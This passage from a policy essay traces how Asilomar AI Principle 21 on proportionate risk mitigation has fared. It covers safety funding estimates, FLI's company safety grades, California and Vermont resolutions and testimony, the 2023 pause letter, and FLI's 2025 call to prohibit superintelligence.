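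In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The $1.8 billion in grants is less than 0.6% of that. That figure excludes spending by companies and governments, and government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. But even if companies and governments together spent ten times as much as the philanthropists, the total would be about $20 billion, a fifth of the smaller sum in Jones's slides.

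If the risk of extinction within a decade or so is 5% and mitigation works about as well as Jones assumed, present spending is far too low, and a more accurate count of that spending probably wouldn't change this conclusion. If the risk is 0.1%, even the present budget could be too large unless the money is much more effective than he assumed. The Delphi poll cannot show which estimate is right, because the catastrophes it covers include events far smaller than extinction.

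The field also probably couldn't use $310 billion soon. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on its work. One of its grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the organisation hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". A commenter objected that he could name five organisations able to make good use of another $10 million. Even if he is right, that is far less than $310 billion. Mitigation on Jones's scale would probably have to include slowing AI development, with most of the cost coming from lost output, as it did during the pandemic.

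Funding for AI safety also depends on the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Safety budgets could then rise and fall with the value of AI companies, even if the risk stayed the same.

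### Grades for company practices

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts chosen by FLI, including Stuart Russell, a signatory of the Asilomar principles, then graded the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged their grades.

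Existential safety was the weakest area. It covers companies' strategies for extreme risks, their monitoring of the AI systems they use internally, their technical safety research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

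FLI is an advocate as well as an assessor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Companies score better on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and on another if they answer FLI's survey. Neither indicator counts towards the existential safety grade, and the reviewers set the grades, but FLI chose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. FLI also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and that poor disclosure can look like poor safety.

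The index comes closer than anything else to the outside judgement that Principle 21 lacks. However, it grades practices rather than spending, and it holds every company to the same standards whatever its size, whereas Principle 21 ties the effort required to the risk. If Mistral's models add little to the danger of extinction, Anthropic's D+ could be a more serious breach of the principle than Mistral's F, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable systems in the world.

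## Citations in legislatures and open letters, 2018 to 2026

People have seldom cited Principle 21 by itself. California lawmakers considered the 23 principles together, and when FLI called for a pause in AI development in 2023, it quoted Principle 20. The main exception is the testimony Anthony Aguirre submitted to Vermont legislators in 2021.

### Two resolutions in California

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in April 2018. Its preamble contains the full text of all 23 principles, including Principle 21. In the part that the two houses resolved, however, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) only expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and of related public policy.

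The resolution met no opposition. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 73 of the Assembly's 80 members as sponsors. An Assembly committee approved it 10 to 0 in June, and the full Assembly adopted it six days later. The Senate's judiciary committee approved it 5 to 0 in August, with two members not voting, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 30 August.

CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) records four discussions of the resolution totaling 62 minutes, half of that time in the Senate committee. Outside the hearings, Kiley presented the resolution as a way to start a conversation. He expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", as Nick-Kearney reported in *Kiley*, a Techwire article on his plans for 2019, and thought the Legislature had looked at it only narrowly. He pointed out that the principles ask for dialogue with legislators, which is the subject of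 Principle 3. After the Senate vote, he told the Future of Life Institute that the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. None of these remarks concerned catastrophic risk. The examples of the principles in *Kiley* cover research goals, research funding, personal data and autonomous weapons, but not Principle 21.

ACR 215 was a concurrent resolution, so it created no duties. California's lawmakers can make a statute only by passing a bill, which then goes to the governor. ACR 215 did not go to the governor, and it gave no agency a task or a budget. The word "must" in Principle 21 therefore remained non-binding in California. Senators did not vote on Principle 21 separately, so the 39 votes are weak evidence of what they thought about it. Kiley hoped to build on the resolution in 2019 and named three senators who had been receptive.

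Five years later another Republican, Josh Hoover, introduced a near copy, ACR 96. By then ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger political subject, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), quoted that statement and reprinted Principle 21, which refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". Yet the analyst, Julie Salley, wrote on the next page that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the extinction statement. She may have meant only that Hoover's text did not single out extinction, which is fair. But a legislator who read her commentary without the list of principles would not have learned that one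 of them mentioned existential risk.

No organisation, including FLI, registered support for or opposition to ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August 2023, with six members absent, as part of its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial items that members approve without debate. The Senate sent it to the judiciary committee nine days later. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists no later action and gives its status as "Failed". The resolution died when the two-year session ended on 30 November 2024. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, wrongly gives that date as its enactment date, probably because the compiler mistook the end of the session for passage.

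Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the committee did not act. Senators may have seen no need to endorse the same list a second time. They had also just backed a different one. The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023) took effect on the day that ACR 96 reached the judiciary committee. It committed lawmakers to "examining and implementing" the principles in the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is a firmer promise than support for guiding values. The Blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives, and none of their headings mentions catastrophic risk.

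### Testimony in Vermont

In April 2021 Aguirre submitted written testimony for FLI on a Vermont bill, H.263, and highlighted Principle 21 and a few other principles. He also filed a copy of the full list with the Vermont Legislature.

The Vermont Legislature's *H.263* (2021) was an unlikely place for Principle 21, which is best known for the words "catastrophic or existential". The bill concerned the state's own "development, use, and procurement of automated decision systems", meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. The likely harms of such software are errors and discrimination. Lucy Rogers, a representative who worked on the legislation, worried that an algorithm could learn from a sexist or racist workplace to stop hiring diverse candidates. Principle 21 applies to these harms too. A state agency could follow it by checking a program that recommends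 prison sentences much more thoroughly than one that sorts email.

After a year of testimony, the House Energy and Technology Committee merged H.263 into another bill, H.410, which the House passed unanimously, as the consumer group VPIRG reported in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*. The merged bill would have set up a commission to list the state's uses of AI, adopt standards for them and write a code of ethics. It became law in 2022, with the commission replaced by an advisory council and a new AI division in the state's digital services agency. Brian Cina, the lead sponsor of both bills, said the merged bill addressed many of the recommendations of Vermont's AI task force, which had finished its work in 2020. He did not mention the Asilomar principles, and there is no sign that Aguirre's use of Principle 21 changed the text.

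### The pause letter and Principle 20

The Future of Life Institute appealed much more prominently to its principles on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The opening paragraph quotes Principle 20, which calls for "commensurate care and resources", but the letter does not include Principle 21.

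FLI first claims that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. It then uses Principle 20 as the standard of care and states that "this level of planning and management is not happening". As evidence, it describes labs racing to build systems that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control. It does not estimate how much care the labs were taking or how much would have been enough.

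Principle 20 alone does not justify a pause, even if the labs were falling short, because a lab could accept the criticism and hire more safety researchers while still training larger models. FLI therefore added another rule, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". It argued that nobody had that confidence about systems beyond GPT-4, so the labs should wait. During the pause, they and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly.

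This argument depends mainly on the rule about confidence, which is only partly proportional. FLI wanted the required confidence to increase with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects". On the choice Patrick Lin had posed in 2017, this rule ties precaution to the possible damage, without multiplying it by a probability. A lab that thought disaster very unlikely could cite Principle 21 in its defence, because a low probability reduces the expected impact. Principle 20 would be harder to use this way, because it concerns the size of the change that AI could bring. This may be why FLI chose Principle 20, though it gave no reason. It may also simply have wanted the phrase "profound change in the history of life on Earth" near the top of the letter.

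The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also did not base the six-month length of the pause on a calculation of what the risk required. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, it conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would help to channel political will. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the halt to recombinant DNA experiments around the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a precedent. But as Blue and Hogan point out, the biologists stopped first and then met to work out the conditions for resuming. FLI held its meeting first and asked for a halt six years later, when several companies were already competing to sell the technology, and none of the leading labs stopped.

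Principle 20 reached another legislature through the letter. In May 2023 a member of the California Assembly introduced a joint resolution, AJR 6, urging the federal government to impose the six-month moratorium. CalMatters (2023) reproduces the text, much of which comes straight from the letter. It includes FLI's reply to a remark by OpenAI about limiting the growth of computing power, "We agree. That point is now", which the Legislature would have adopted as its own statement by passing the resolution. The resolution went to a committee, which never voted on it.

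### From a pause to a prohibition

By October 2023 Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was asking for more than a pause. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) told US senators that highly capable general-purpose systems should need independent audits and a licence. Auditors would check, among other things, that the expected benefits of releasing a system outweighed its risks, a test close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For superintelligence, he proposed that the government grant no licence until "we can be absolutely certain" that adequate protocols existed. He justified this stricter rule by defining superintelligence as AI that humans cannot understand or effectively control. He mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles only as one of FLI's past achievements and quoted none of them.

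The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Like Principle 21, the statement is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It does not refer to the 2017 principles.

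Principle 21 ties the mitigation it requires of developers to the expected impact, while the Statement bars them from building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. Suppose scientists agreed that a particular design had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll among living people would be 800,000, so Principle 21 would call for a very large safety programme, but developers who had carried it out could probably go ahead. Under the Statement, they would first need scientists to agree that such odds counted as safe. The public could still refuse, even if the odds were far better, a veto that Principle 21 does not provide.

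The two demands agree if the risk is so high that a halt is the commensurate response. They also differ in scope. The Statement covers only superintelligence, and FLI introduces it by praising the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, so someone could sign it and still want proportionate rules for all other AI. The 2017 principles most similar to it are Principle 22, on self-improving systems, and Principle 23, on superintelligence.

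FLI does not seem to have explained or acknowledged the move from proportionate mitigation to prohibition, though it has given reasons for the prohibition. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which is FLI's press release for the launch despite its later date, reports that leading experts think superintelligence is less than ten years away and that nobody knows how to control it. Both points would raise the expected impact, so FLI could have defended the prohibition as an application of Principle 21, but it relied on public consent instead. Aguirre complained that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". In FLI's poll of Americans, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark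 inferred from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, since people can reject unregulated development without having a view on a race.

Stuart Russell, who signed both the 2017 principles and the Statement, came closest to reconciling them. He said that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could well cause human extinction. That is nearly the reasoning of Principle 21, which bases the strength of the measures on the probability and size of the harm. This reasoning fits the Statement's condition about safety well but does not account for its condition about public buy-in, which would apply even to a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

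### Recent citations

Citations of Principle 21 in 2025 and 2026 are very hard to find. No law, bill or legislative hearing from those years appears to use it, and scholars usually discuss the Asilomar list as a whole or choose other examples from it. In a 2024 critique, for example, Blue and Hogan accuse FLI of steering attention towards existential risk. They examine Principles 1, 3, 4, 12 and 14 for vagueness and quote Principle 20 from the pause letter, but they never quote Principle 21, although it is the only one of the 23 that contains the word "existential".

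Searches for the Asilomar AI Principles can also turn up a newer set with a similar name. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at the same conference grounds to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), who served as the conference's secretariat, adopted seven principles based on those discussions and published them in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In 2017, by contrast, FLI's participants had voted on each principle. The new list neither revises nor cites the old one. One of its principles resembles Principle 21 in asking AI developers to support stronger oversight "as risks increase", but it also calls preventing extinction risks an "overriding priority", which leaves less room for weighing them against other harms. The secretariat went further still on nuclear weapons, where it wanted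 new command and control systems deployed only when they are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

Lawmakers have also adopted rules that, like Principle 21, match safeguards to risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike ACR 215, SB 53 creates enforceable duties. Neither law cites the Asilomar list, and regulators were matching safeguards to risk long before 2017, so the resemblance is poor evidence that Principle 21 influenced either law.
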